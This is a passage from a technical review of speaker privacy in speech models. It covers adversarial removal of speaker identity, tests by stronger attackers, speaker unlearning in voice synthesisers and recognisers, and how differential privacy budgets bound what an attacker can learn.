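Ganin and Lempitsky note that the classifier's loss measures the difference between two groups only if the classifier is as good as it can be. The longer version of their work, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, uses a measure called the H-divergence, where H is a set of classifiers, such as all linear ones. For Ana and Ben it is

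d = 2 × max |P(h says "Ana" for Ana's speech) − P(h says "Ana" for Ben's speech)|

with the maximum taken over every classifier h in H. It runs from 0, when no classifier in the set can separate the two speakers, to 2, when one of them separates them perfectly. The adversary is a single member of H and may be far from the best one. Even d = 0 covers only the classifiers in H, so a larger network might still succeed. After the fourth step in the example, d is 2, because a classifier that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right.

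With more speakers, the encoder can make the adversarial classifier fail by making each speaker's vectors resemble another's. If Ana's vectors move to where Ben's were, Ben's to where Chloe's were and Chloe's to where Ana's were, the old classifier is wrong every time, but a new one can learn the new positions. Choi, Kang and Kim (2026) raise this objection in *SISER* to gradient reversal, which makes the classifier fail without specifying how. They instead train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when every speaker gets the same probability. This rules out the swap, but only as measured by one classifier.

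Choi and colleagues used adversarial training to improve emotion recognition. On actors outside the training data, accuracy rose from 56.46% without an adversary to 56.95% with gradient reversal and 60.63% with the entropy objective. They did not train a new speaker classifier on the finished encoder, so the improvement doesn't establish that the encoder lost speaker information. They also trained the adversary on only eight speakers in each run.

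*Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026) warns that the adversary used in training can fall to chance while the listener's identity remains recoverable. The solution is to freeze the encoder and train a new attacker on its output, as the paper does for a model that predicts when listeners will say things like "mm-hm".

### What a new attacker found in text

The best-known demonstration comes from text. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the writer's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age group. Each attribute had two equally common values, and the adversaries' accuracy ended up near the 50% expected from guessing.

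Elazar and Goldberg then froze each encoder and trained an attacker with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. In the sentiment and race experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the new attacker's was 56.0%.

| Main task | Attribute | New attacker, encoder trained without adversary | New attacker, encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
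| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, adversarial training removed some of the information on race and very little on gender and age. They tried larger adversaries, heavier weights on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. The best setting varied between experiments, and none reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance.

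*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, complicated this result by testing the gender and age attackers on new writing. On new authors from the same collection of tweets, accuracy was about 53.5% for both attributes. On other tweets, blogs, reviews and social media posts, it was mostly close to 50%; the exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%. Attackers on encoders trained without an adversary also dropped to around 50% on these other sources. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned quirks of one sample, and that the original experiment could not establish a leak beyond it. They did not repeat the test for race, where Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

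A speech attacker can make the same mistake if all of a person's recordings come from one microphone and one audiobook. It may be recognising the microphone rather than the voice, and testing it on a different recording session would reveal that.

### Naming known speakers and linking new ones

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, tested adversarial training in a speech recogniser whose encoder would run on a user's phone and whose decoder would run on a server. The adversary was a recurrent network that classified speech as coming from one of 251 LibriSpeech speakers. They trained the recogniser, then the adversary on its own so that it would start out strong, and then both together for 15 passes through about 97 hours of speech. The weight α plays the role of λ.

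They ran two attacks on the frozen encoder. For the first, closed-set identification, they trained the adversary for five more passes and used it to identify the same 251 people from new utterances. For the second, open-set verification, they trained a new speaker-embedding network on the encoder's output, using nearly 1,400 hours of speech, and tested it on 29 people absent from all the training data.

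| | Acoustic input | Encoder, no adversary | Encoder, α = 0.5 | Encoder, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification accuracy, 251 known speakers | 93.1% | 46.3% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Equal error rate, 29 new speakers | 5.72% | 23.07% | 21.97% | 19.56% |
| Word error rate | – | 10.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Adversarial training came close to removing the speaker as measured by the first attack (guessing would be right 0.4% of the time), but it made people slightly easier to link in the second. The equal error rate (EER) fell modestly in that test, which covered 29 people, though it fell for both men and women. Ordinary training for transcription had already quadrupled the EER, and adding the adversary gave no further protection.

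Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise to unseen speakers. They suggest that the adversary may have been too small, trained on too few speakers, or trained on the wrong task, since it learned to classify speakers and not to verify them. But the verifier was also a new network with far more training data, whereas the identifier resumed from the weights that the encoder had learned to defeat. The identifier may therefore have missed some identifying information that was still available for the 251 known speakers. Training the new network to identify those speakers would have settled whether it did. Whatever the reason, an attacker with a public speech collection could link recordings from such a phone at least as well as before.

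### Recognisers and codecs since 2019

In *On-Device Speaker Anonymization of Acoustic Embeddings for ASR* (2023), Jalal, Peso Parada and colleagues at Samsung varied the position of the reversal layer in a speech recogniser with 12 encoder layers. They trained a synthesiser to turn the vectors at a given layer back into audio, then measured how often a speaker classifier identified the speaker from that audio. The classifier was right 96.9% of the time on the original recordings.

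| Position of the reversal layer | Speaker accuracy from layer 3 | Speaker accuracy from layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 22.1% |
| Layer 1 | 73.9% | 42.9% |
| Layer 3 (better of two settings) | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| Layer 5 | not reported | 18.2% |
| Layer 10 | 68.8% | 70.2% |

Gradient reversal at layer 3 lowered speaker-identification accuracy at that layer by 22 points. Gradient reversal at layer 10 more than tripled accuracy at layer 5, perhaps because the adversary penalises only the speaker information that reaches layer 10, so the encoder can retain it in earlier layers. If a phone transmits the output of layer 5, speaker removal needs to be tested at that layer.

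The synthesiser was new, but the speaker classifier was trained on natural recordings, and Jalal and colleagues do not report retraining it on the synthesised audio. The figures are therefore for a weak attacker. With reversal at layer 5, accuracy from layer 7 was 0.4%, well below the 2.5% expected from guessing among the 40 people in that part of LibriSpeech. Such a low figure suggests the audio was too unlike natural speech for the classifier to recognise speakers, in which case the result would not show how much identity information the vectors still held.

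Tura-Vecino, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-Preserving Speech Representation Learning*, used gradient reversal in an Amazon codec that encodes speech as several streams of tokens. The first stream is meant to carry words and expression, and the others the voice. A speaker classifier with a reversal layer is applied to the first stream and was trained on studio recordings of just over 1,000 speakers. They found that reversal alone badly damaged the content, because destroying information is the easiest way to defeat a classifier, so they also trained the first stream to match a middle layer of HuBERT. They acknowledge that reversal gives no guarantee for unseen speakers, and added random noise during training for that reason.

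To test the codec, the researchers rebuilt speech from the first stream alone and used TitaNet, an existing speaker-verification model, to compare recordings from 7,974 people. For each person, they ranked everyone by similarity to a test recording and averaged the true speaker's rank over 100 trials. Random guessing would give an average rank of about 3,988.

| First stream of | Median rank, both recordings rebuilt | Most exposed 1% of speakers: rank at or below | Word error rate |
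|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's codec, trained without noise | 495 | 35 | not reported |
| Amazon's codec, trained with noise | 1,029 | 160 | 9.1% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 1,930 | 775 | 7.7% |

SpeechTokenizer, an earlier codec that also learns its first stream from a self-supervised model, protected speakers' identities better than Amazon's codec and preserved more words. It has no speaker adversary, as Tura-Vecino and colleagues describe it. However, it lost much more of the expression. The emotion in its output had a correlation of 0.27 with the emotion in the original, against 0.53 for Amazon's codec. Both versions of Amazon's codec used reversal, so the comparison cannot show how much reversal contributed. The attacker was TitaNet, used without retraining on the codec's output, which makes this a lazy-informed attack.

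### A stronger attacker in 2026

Chae and Son (2026), in *From Sound to Occupancy*, ran the test that most of these studies lack, though on a different kind of encoder. It is part of an office sensor that detects people by sound to control lighting and ventilation. Each second, the sensor sends a server a vector of 32 numbers, which the server uses to estimate whether someone made a sound. Chae and Son trained the encoder against an adversary with 251 speakers, froze it, and then trained a new recurrent network as the attacker, using labelled speech from 40 other people. This attacker was also stronger than the adversary because it received the whole sequence of vectors, not just their average and maximum.

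| Encoder | Speaker named among 40 | Sex identified | Detection of human sounds (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numbers, no adversary | 68.6% | 75.3% | 0.869 |
| 32 numbers, λ = 1 | 60.3% | 73.2% | 0.863 |
| 32 numbers, λ = 3 | 55.3% | 60.1% | 0.874 |
| 8 numbers, no adversary | 46.6% | 66.7% | 0.859 |
| 8 numbers, λ = 3 | 33.6% | 85.5% | 0.740 |

AUC is the probability that a second of audio with a human sound scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is chance. At 32 numbers, the adversary barely reduced detection, but the attacker kept about 80% of its above-chance accuracy. Sending fewer numbers worked better than training against an adversary. Combining the two lowered speaker accuracy further, but it also damaged detection and made the speaker's sex much easier to identify. An encoder can therefore get worse at hiding an attribute that its adversary doesn't target.

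Chae and Son trained each encoder only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who had clean speech recorded close to the microphone and labelled examples of every candidate. Even so, identifying the speaker 55.3% of the time, against 2.5% by chance, is a large leak. Their reconstruction attack recovered at most 1% of the words from the same encoder's output, and the encoder needed to preserve far less detail than a speech recogniser does.

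### Compared with editing the vectors directly

Direct edits are much easier to apply than adversarial training. An engineer can fit LEACE, or the subtraction that Ruggiero and colleagues use, to the vectors of a finished encoder and refit it after discovering a leak. Adversarial training changes the encoder's weights, so the systems that use its vectors usually have to adapt too, and every new adversary or value of λ requires another training run. Some runs fail, as in the tests by Jalal and colleagues, where large weights on the adversary kept the recogniser from learning and it output mostly blanks and misaligned words.

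An adversary has the same weakness as LEACE on new speakers, because it penalises only the cues that separate its training speakers. Unlike a linear edit, an adversarial encoder can in principle remove nonlinear traces of the speaker. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, the adversary of Guta and colleagues hid LibriSpeech speakers far better than Eta-WavLM's subtraction did, but the adversary had trained on those speakers.

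The results for unfamiliar voices don't show whether LEACE or adversarial training works better, because the attackers differed. LEACE fitted to 40 people left 67% of the above-chance accuracy on 40 others, measured with a linear probe on a single slice of speech. Chae and Son's adversary left about 80%, measured with a recurrent network on whole utterances. More training speakers reduced the leak for LEACE and might do the same for an adversary. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) includes more voices without labelling them by taking the adversary's targets from a separate speaker-recognition model trained on 5,994 people, though it aims to detect fake speech, not to protect privacy.

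Adversarial training's effect on speech recognition accuracy varies widely. The adversary used by Srivastava and colleagues raised the word error rate by 15% in relative terms. Jalal and colleagues report that the setting that hid speakers best at layer 3 lowered the error rate from 6.14% to 5.76% on LibriSpeech's clean development recordings, a 6.2% relative improvement, but raised it from 16.28% to 17.63% on the harder test recordings. Gentler settings improved recognition on both sets of recordings, but Jalal and colleagues report no speaker accuracy for them.

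One direct edit, a LEACE deletion, brought leakage on new speakers below 10% but raised the phone error rate by about 25% in relative terms. Nobody has yet trained the same attacker on a LEACE-edited encoder and an adversarially trained encoder with equal word error rates.

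## Can a trained model be made to forget particular speakers?

Erasure and adversarial training are meant to hide the identity of every speaker. A person who asks a company to stop copying her voice, or to remove traces of her recordings from a model, needs a change that applies only to her, which researchers call speaker unlearning. Speaker unlearning avoids one problem that weakened LEACE, because the engineer knows whose voice to remove and usually has recordings of it.

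### Deleting the recordings

The obvious approach is to delete the person's recordings and retrain the model from scratch. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, tried this with VoiceBox, a speech synthesiser designed by Meta that reads text aloud in the voice from a three-second recording. They trained one copy on LibriHeavy, which has about 50,000 hours of audiobook speech from 7,000 people. They trained a second copy without the recordings of ten of those people, which averaged about 20 minutes per person.

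Imitation was measured as the cosine similarity between the speaker embeddings of the prompt and the synthesised speech. Two real recordings of the same person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of two different people scored 0.09. For the ten chosen speakers, the original model scored 0.708 and the retrained model 0.687. Retraining barely reduced imitation, because the model could still copy any voice from a prompt.

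Stopping the imitation therefore means adding an exception to a general ability.

### Answering with a random voice

Kim and colleagues' main method, teacher-guided unlearning, trains the synthesiser to respond to a forgotten speaker's prompt in a random voice. It builds on the way VoiceBox learns to turn noise into speech. Ordinary training takes a recording x₁ and some random noise x₀, and mixes them in a random proportion t:

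w = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

The network v receives the mixture w, the text y and an unmasked part of the recording, c, which reveals the voice. It learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the recording. Leaving out a very small constant, the loss over the masked part is

L_keep = ‖(x₁ − x₀) − v(w, y, c)‖²

If VoiceBox receives a text but no voice prompt, it still produces speech, in a voice that depends on the starting noise. Teacher-guided unlearning uses a frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, to generate such a reading, x̄. A second copy then learns to produce x̄ even though its prompt, c_f, comes from a forgotten speaker:

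L_forget = ‖(x̄ − x₀) − v(w̄, y, c_f)‖², where w̄ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x̄

L = 0.2 × L_keep + 0.8 × L_forget

L_keep is computed on everyone else's recordings so that the model can still copy their voices. The teacher is useful because the target has to match the timing of the text, and nobody has recordings of random speakers reading the same sentences with the same timing.

Sample-guided unlearning is a simpler method that does not use the teacher. It joins a forgotten speaker's recording to another person's, masks the other person's speech, and trains the model to fill it in using that person's voice. The masked section then has speech on only one side, whereas in ordinary training it often has speech on both.

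Kim and colleagues compared both with two standard unlearning methods. One, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on the forgotten speakers' recordings. The other, the divergence method, pushes the model's output for those speakers away from the original model's.

| Method | Similarity to forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word error rate, forgotten | Word error rate, others |
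|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Divergence | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The divergence method hid the voices mainly by producing noise. Teacher-guided unlearning kept the speech intelligible and barely affected other speakers. Listeners agreed with the verifier. When 25 people rated how closely the output resembled the forgotten speaker's prompt on a scale from 1 to 5, the average fell from 4.44 to 1.28. The method also worked on one person who was not in the training data, lowering similarity from 0.678 to 0.186.

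A similarity of 0.169 is nearly twice the average for two different speakers and at the top of the range that covers the middle half of such pairs (0.02 to 0.17), so some resemblance may remain. The test also used an existing verifier trained on ordinary speech. A stronger test would retrain the verifier on the unlearned model's output, as a semi-informed attacker does with anonymised speech.

### Is the voice really random?

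An unlearned model could avoid copying a speaker by always responding to her prompts in the same altered voice. If it only raised her pitch, for example, an attacker could lower it again. Kim and colleagues therefore designed spk-ZRF (speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting), a score for how random the output voices are.

For each test sentence, they generate one reading with the speaker's prompt, using the model under test, and one without any prompt, using the original model. They convert the two speaker embeddings into probability distributions P and Q with the softmax function, which makes all the numbers positive and scales them to sum to 1. They then compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical:

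JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is 1 minus the average JSD over all the sentences, and a higher score is supposed to mean a more random voice.

Teacher-guided unlearning scored 0.871 on the forgotten speakers. The original model, which copied their voices faithfully, scored 0.846, so the measure has a narrow range in practice. Even a model that chose voices perfectly at random would not score 1, because two independently chosen random voices differ from each other.

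A more serious problem is that a model can score well by always using the same voice. JSD is convex, so the divergence between Q and the average of many distributions is never larger than the average of their separate divergences from Q. Suppose one model answers in many random voices and another always answers in a single voice whose distribution is the average of theirs. The second model will score at least as high as the first. A high spk-ZRF cannot establish by itself that the forgotten identity is gone, although the survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) treats it as a sign of this. A more direct test of randomness would be to compare the model's answers to the same speaker's prompts with one another.

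### The model still recognises the speaker

In their main robustness test, Kim and colleagues checked whether unlearning harms people who sound like a forgotten speaker. They selected prompts from other people that had a similarity above 0.40 to a forgotten speaker's recording. The original model copied these voices with a similarity of 0.637, compared with 0.622 after teacher-guided unlearning and 0.411 after sample-guided unlearning.

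The small drop is good for the lookalikes. It also means that the teacher-guided model treats them differently from the forgotten speakers, so its weights must contain information that distinguishes those ten people. Anyone with access to the model and a recording of a person could probably find out whether she had opted out by checking whether the model copies her voice as well as it copies strangers' voices.

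An attacker might also alter the prompt just enough that the model no longer treats it as a forgotten speaker's, then reverse the alteration in the output. The robustness tests did not cover this attack, but they did vary guidance, a setting that controls how strongly VoiceBox follows the text and the prompt. Turning guidance off raised similarity to forgotten speakers from 0.169 to 0.265 and lowered it for everyone else to 0.552. The leak is modest, but it required no training or extra recordings.

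### More speakers and other synthesisers

On VoiceBox, forgetting ten speakers worked as well as forgetting one. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to another synthesiser, StyleTTS2, and tested it with up to 100 forgotten speakers. They also tried a version that takes its target voices from real recordings instead of a teacher model and adds a penalty when the output resembles a forgotten speaker.

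The main measure is an AUC for how well an output's similarity to its prompt separates retained speakers from forgotten ones. An AUC of 0.5 means the model copies both groups equally well.

| Number of speakers forgotten | Original model | Teacher-guided | Real targets plus penalty | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

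With 100 people to forget, the teacher-guided model copied their voices almost as well as it copied anyone else's. The penalty helped but damaged the speech. With one forgotten speaker, the word error rate on that speaker's prompts rose from 2.72% to 7.86%. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the voices become crowded, so pushing the output away from one forgotten speaker moves it towards another.

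The last column is for a much simpler system, which leaves the synthesiser unchanged and replaces any prompt from a forgotten speaker. It works well with any number of speakers if they are always identified correctly, but in practice this depends on a verifier. With a verifier at its default threshold, the system replaced so many other people's prompts that the average similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.87 to about 0.64, the same as for forgotten ones.

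In the study, outputs for forgotten speakers also often closely resemble some other forgotten speaker, with an average best match of 0.91 among 15 people. But the original model and the perfect filter have the same score, so the number may mainly reflect how easy it is to find a similar voice in a group. This makes it weak evidence that unlearning leaks identity.

### Subtracting the voice during synthesis

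In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) present TruS, a method that makes a feature-level edit while the synthesiser runs and leaves its weights unchanged. They tested it on F5-TTS, which, like VoiceBox, turns noise into speech over a series of steps.

Before any request arrives, an engineer runs the synthesiser on prompts from 30 people who have not opted out, and averages their activations at each layer and step. This average, P, stands for a typical voice. When a prompt comes from someone who has opted out, TruS compares the activations X with the average and computes a direction of length 1:

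S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

It then subtracts 1.2 times the component of X along that direction:

X′ = X − 1.2 (X·S) S

Suppose activations have only two numbers, the average is (3, 1), and the speaker who opted out has (3, 5). The difference is (0, 4), so S is (0, 1) and X·S is 5. The edit changes the second number to 5 − 1.2 × 5 = −1, which moves the speaker from 4 above the average to 2 below it. A factor of 1 would have deleted the component, but 1.2 multiplies it by −0.2, which leaves a smaller copy with the opposite sign.

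TruS selects where to edit by measuring the cosine similarity between X and P at every layer and step, since a low value suggests that the activations are specific to this speaker. It edits a layer only if the layer's average similarity is below the mean for all layers plus one standard deviation. Within that layer, it edits only the steps whose similarity is below the layer's average.

TruS takes the direction from the speaker's own prompt, so unlike LEACE, it doesn't rely on a subspace fitted to other people. It lowered similarity by about the same amount for people inside and outside the training data, from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in the data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten others. The word error rate stayed about the same for the first group but rose from 2.03% to 3.26% for the second.

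Lee and colleagues also ran the two earlier methods on F5-TTS, using Kim and colleagues' released code:

| Method | Similarity to forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Training time on two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original F5-TTS | 0.657 | 0.678 | – |
| Sample-guided | 0.106 | 0.290 | 48 hours |
| Teacher-guided | 0.510 | 0.549 | 430 hours |
| TruS | 0.477 | 0.678 | None |

TruS reduced the similarity by 0.18. Lee and colleagues do not give a score for unrelated voices, but it seems to be around 0.1, judging by sample-guided unlearning, which made the model answer nearly everyone in an unrelated voice. If so, TruS removed about a third of the resemblance. Editing every layer barely helped, lowering the similarity only to 0.462.

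Teacher-guided unlearning did far worse here than on VoiceBox, where similarity fell to 0.169. It was also weaker on StyleTTS2. The settings may not have suited the new synthesisers, or the method may depend on something particular to VoiceBox. So far, its strong results come from the group that developed it.

The 0.678 for other speakers also needs a caveat, since the researchers specified which prompts came from people who had opted out, and TruS left the rest untouched. A real service would have to compare every new prompt with stored speaker embeddings of those people, so anyone who opted out would have to leave a voiceprint with the company indefinitely. The service would also make mistakes, as the verifier in Lertpetchpun and colleagues' filter did.

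Even with perfect matching, TruS protects people only from users who cannot switch it off, because the weights retain the full ability to copy their voices. F5-TTS is public, so anyone can download it and run it without the edit.

### Bringing a voice back

Changing the weights is meant to close that gap, but an attacker can retrain them. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues report taking the VoiceBox model that had been made to forget ten speakers and training it further on those speakers' recordings.

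| Model | Speech per forgotten speaker | Similarity to forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| After unlearning | – | 0.169 | 0.631 |
| After further training | 15 minutes | 0.735 | 0.303 |
| After further training | 1 minute | 0.162 | 0.226 |

When the attacker used 15 minutes of speech from each of the ten speakers, the model imitated them slightly more closely than it had before unlearning, but it lost most of its ability to copy anyone else. Kim and colleagues argue that this was not true recovery, because the attacker had in effect built a new synthesiser for ten voices and could have done so with other software. They may be right, but they did not train an ordinary synthesiser on the same recordings for comparison. The distinction also makes little difference to the person being imitated.

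The failure with one minute of speech offers limited reassurance. Training ran for 14,500 steps on about ten minutes of audio in total, which destroyed the model's general ability to copy voices. An attacker could train for less time or mix in recordings of other people to preserve that ability.

Later work from the same group suggests that mixing in other people would be effective. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, studied what happens when requests to be forgotten arrive one at a time. They assumed that the company deletes each person's recordings after dealing with the request. The first speaker's similarity changed as follows:

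| Method | After request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 | Other speakers after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.649 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| Sample-guided | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.315 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.557 |

After the second request, the teacher-guided model could copy the first speaker again, although it had received none of her recordings in the meantime. Its copies scored 0.612 for similarity to her voice, which is a clear match. In the researchers' tests of real speech, recordings of different people scored up to 0.32 and recordings of the same person scored 0.46 or more. They attribute the recovery to the part of the loss that keeps the model good at copying everyone else, which strengthens copying in general and does nothing to preserve the exception for the first speaker. They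 did not test this explanation by training on other people's recordings alone. If they are right, an attacker with the weights could restore the model's ability to copy a removed speaker using only public recordings of strangers.

CORTIS, their remedy, restricts each round of training in two ways. It updates only the 30% of weights that matter most for forgetting the current speaker relative to their importance for other speakers and earlier requests. It also records the main directions in which the weights moved during earlier requests, as the columns of a matrix U. After each later training step, it removes those directions from the change in the weights, δ:

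δ′ = δ − UUᵀδ

This is the same projection that deletes a speaker subspace from a vector, applied to weight changes. Without it, the first speaker's similarity rose to 0.334 by the third request and the second speaker's to 0.397. When the projection was used in a longer sequence of five speakers, similarity stayed below 0.20 for all five but fell to 0.527 for other speakers.

The company can delete the recordings, but CORTIS still needs quantities computed from them, including U and a score for how much each weight mattered to each forgotten speaker. The protection also depends on the company applying the projection every time it trains the model, a step an attacker would leave out. Kim, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether attackers could recover voices through further training, unusual prompts or edits to the activations.

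A fair recovery test needs a control, since further training can teach a model things it never knew. In image generation, *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned models with models retrained without the forgotten material, training both on the same 20 examples for 50 steps. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, every unlearned model regained more of the forgotten attribute than the retrained one, suggesting that traces had survived. On handwritten digits, the result was the opposite. Each result comes from a single run.

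That control would not work for a synthesiser like VoiceBox, because a retrained copy can imitate the speaker before the attack begins. A better control might be a synthesiser trained on the same recordings as the unlearned model that could never copy voices from a prompt.

### Forgetting who was in the training data

A retrained model is a better standard for speech recognisers, where the aim is to remove the traces of someone's recordings. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a recogniser behave as if it had never been trained on certain people, while still transcribing their speech as well as a stranger's.

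HuBERT was fine-tuned on VCTK, a collection of short English sentences, with 95 speakers to be retained and five to be forgotten. Eight other people served as new speakers for testing. A reference model was trained on only the 95 retained speakers.

To remove the traces, they attached a small speaker classifier to layer 6 of HuBERT's 12, trained it with the encoder frozen, and used it to compute an embedding z of each utterance. They grouped the forgotten speakers' embeddings into clusters and found each cluster's centre, c. They then unfroze the encoder and trained it to push the embeddings away from the centres, with the loss

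L = ln(1 + e^(cos(z, c)/τ))

where τ sets how sharply the penalty rises. The loss is high when an embedding points towards its centre and low when it points away. Ordinary transcription training on the 95 retained speakers continued at the same time. Ok and colleagues call this dispersion, but the loss would also fall if all of a speaker's embeddings moved together to the opposite side. A new classifier could then find them there.

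Their membership inference attack uses logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict from the encoder's vectors whether an utterance comes from a speaker in the training data. They tested it on utterances that were not in any training set, so it had to detect the speaker rather than rely on memorised recordings.

| Model | Attack accuracy, forgotten speakers | Attack accuracy, retained speakers | Word error rate, forgotten | Word error rate, new speakers |
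|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 70.4% | 8.90% | 7.69% |
| Retrained without the five | 52.7% | 69.8% | 11.05% | 7.06% |
| After dispersion | 52.6% | 74.8% | 9.55% | 7.30% |

For the forgotten speakers, the attack was almost exactly as accurate against the model after dispersion as against the retrained model. A retrained model is the right comparison, and few studies of speech unlearning include one. But the evidence is thin because the test set is small. VCTK has roughly 400 sentences per person, so holding out a tenth for testing gives about 200 recordings from five people. With so few recordings, a difference of three or four points could easily be chance, and the unlearning lowered accuracy by only 7.5 points.

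The word error rates suggest that the unlearned model kept a trace of the five speakers that the attack missed. The retrained model made more mistakes on these speakers than the original did, presumably because it had not learned from their speech. Dispersion moved the error rate only about 30% of the way to the retrained model's, so the unlearned model may still have been benefiting from their recordings. Better transcription in general does not explain its advantage on the five, because it was slightly worse than the retrained model on new speakers.

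The results by layer show why the retrained model is necessary. In the early layers, the attack exceeded 80% accuracy on both the original model and the retrained one, which was never trained on the five speakers' recordings. The classifier could not have been detecting membership in the retrained model, so it must have relied on something else, such as differences between these voices and the others in the test. At layer 6, accuracy was 75% on the original model and 52% on the retrained one, which is much better evidence that the original model retained a trace of the speakers. Ok and colleagues do not specify which layer produced the 60.1% in their main comparison.

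Success on this test would still leave the five people as recognisable as anyone else.

Some researchers use "speaker unlearning" for nearly the opposite goal. In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) wanted a recogniser to stop transcribing anyone who opts out. Their method, OrthoGrad, raises the loss on that person's speech, but first removes from each update any component that would affect a batch of other people's recordings. In a small version of Whisper, it raised the word error rate on new recordings of the forgotten speaker from 10.06% to 98.53%, and on other people's recordings from 11.08% to 13.98%, averaged over five speakers forgotten one at a time. This would hinder someone trying to transcribe the speaker's private calls, but it would also make the speaker easy to spot, because the recogniser would still work for almost everyone else.

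Stronger membership attacks already exist for synthesisers. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, attacked three synthesisers, including F5-TTS, that had been fine-tuned on private collections of voices. The attacker could only submit prompts and listen to the results. The attack used a speaker-verification network to compare several recordings of a person with the synthesiser's output. The AUC for telling members from non-members exceeded 0.80 in every setting and was close to 1 in the strongest.

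Cai and colleagues did not test models that had undergone unlearning. Teacher-guided unlearning would lower the resemblance their attack relies on, but could reduce it so far that the synthesiser copies the forgotten speaker much worse than it copies a stranger. An attacker could then identify her by looking for unusually poor imitation.

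## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Every result so far depends on the attack used to test it, and a better attack could overturn it. Differential privacy (DP) limits what any attacker can learn, even using methods not yet invented. This limit is mathematically proven for a randomised process, but it covers only the information that passes through that process, and speech anonymisers usually let some information about the speaker bypass it.

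### What a budget allows

In local differential privacy, each person randomises their own data before anyone else receives it. Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, use the standard definition. A random process A satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for every two inputs x and x′ and every set of outputs S,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(x′) ∈ S)

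Suppose an employer knows that one of two employees made an anonymised call and initially thinks them equally likely. With a budget of 1, any output is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely if one of them made the call as if the other did. The employer can therefore be at most 2.7/3.7, or 73%, confident that either one was the caller. If there were 100 equally likely employees, confidence in one of them could rise from 1% to at most 2.7%. With a budget of 100, the ratio can be as high as a 44-digit number, so the output may identify the caller almost with certainty.

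Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, express the same limit in terms of false-accept and false-reject rates. An attacker with a false-accept rate of α must have a false-reject rate of at least 1 − e^ε × α. Setting the two rates equal gives the lowest possible equal error rate (EER), 1/(1 + e^ε).

| Budget ε | Largest ratio e^ε | Highest confidence, two equally likely speakers | Lowest possible EER |
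|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | practically 100% | practically 0% |

When the privacy budget is large, the proof guarantees no meaningful protection. The system doesn't necessarily leak, but attacks are again needed to test whether it does.

### How much noise, and where

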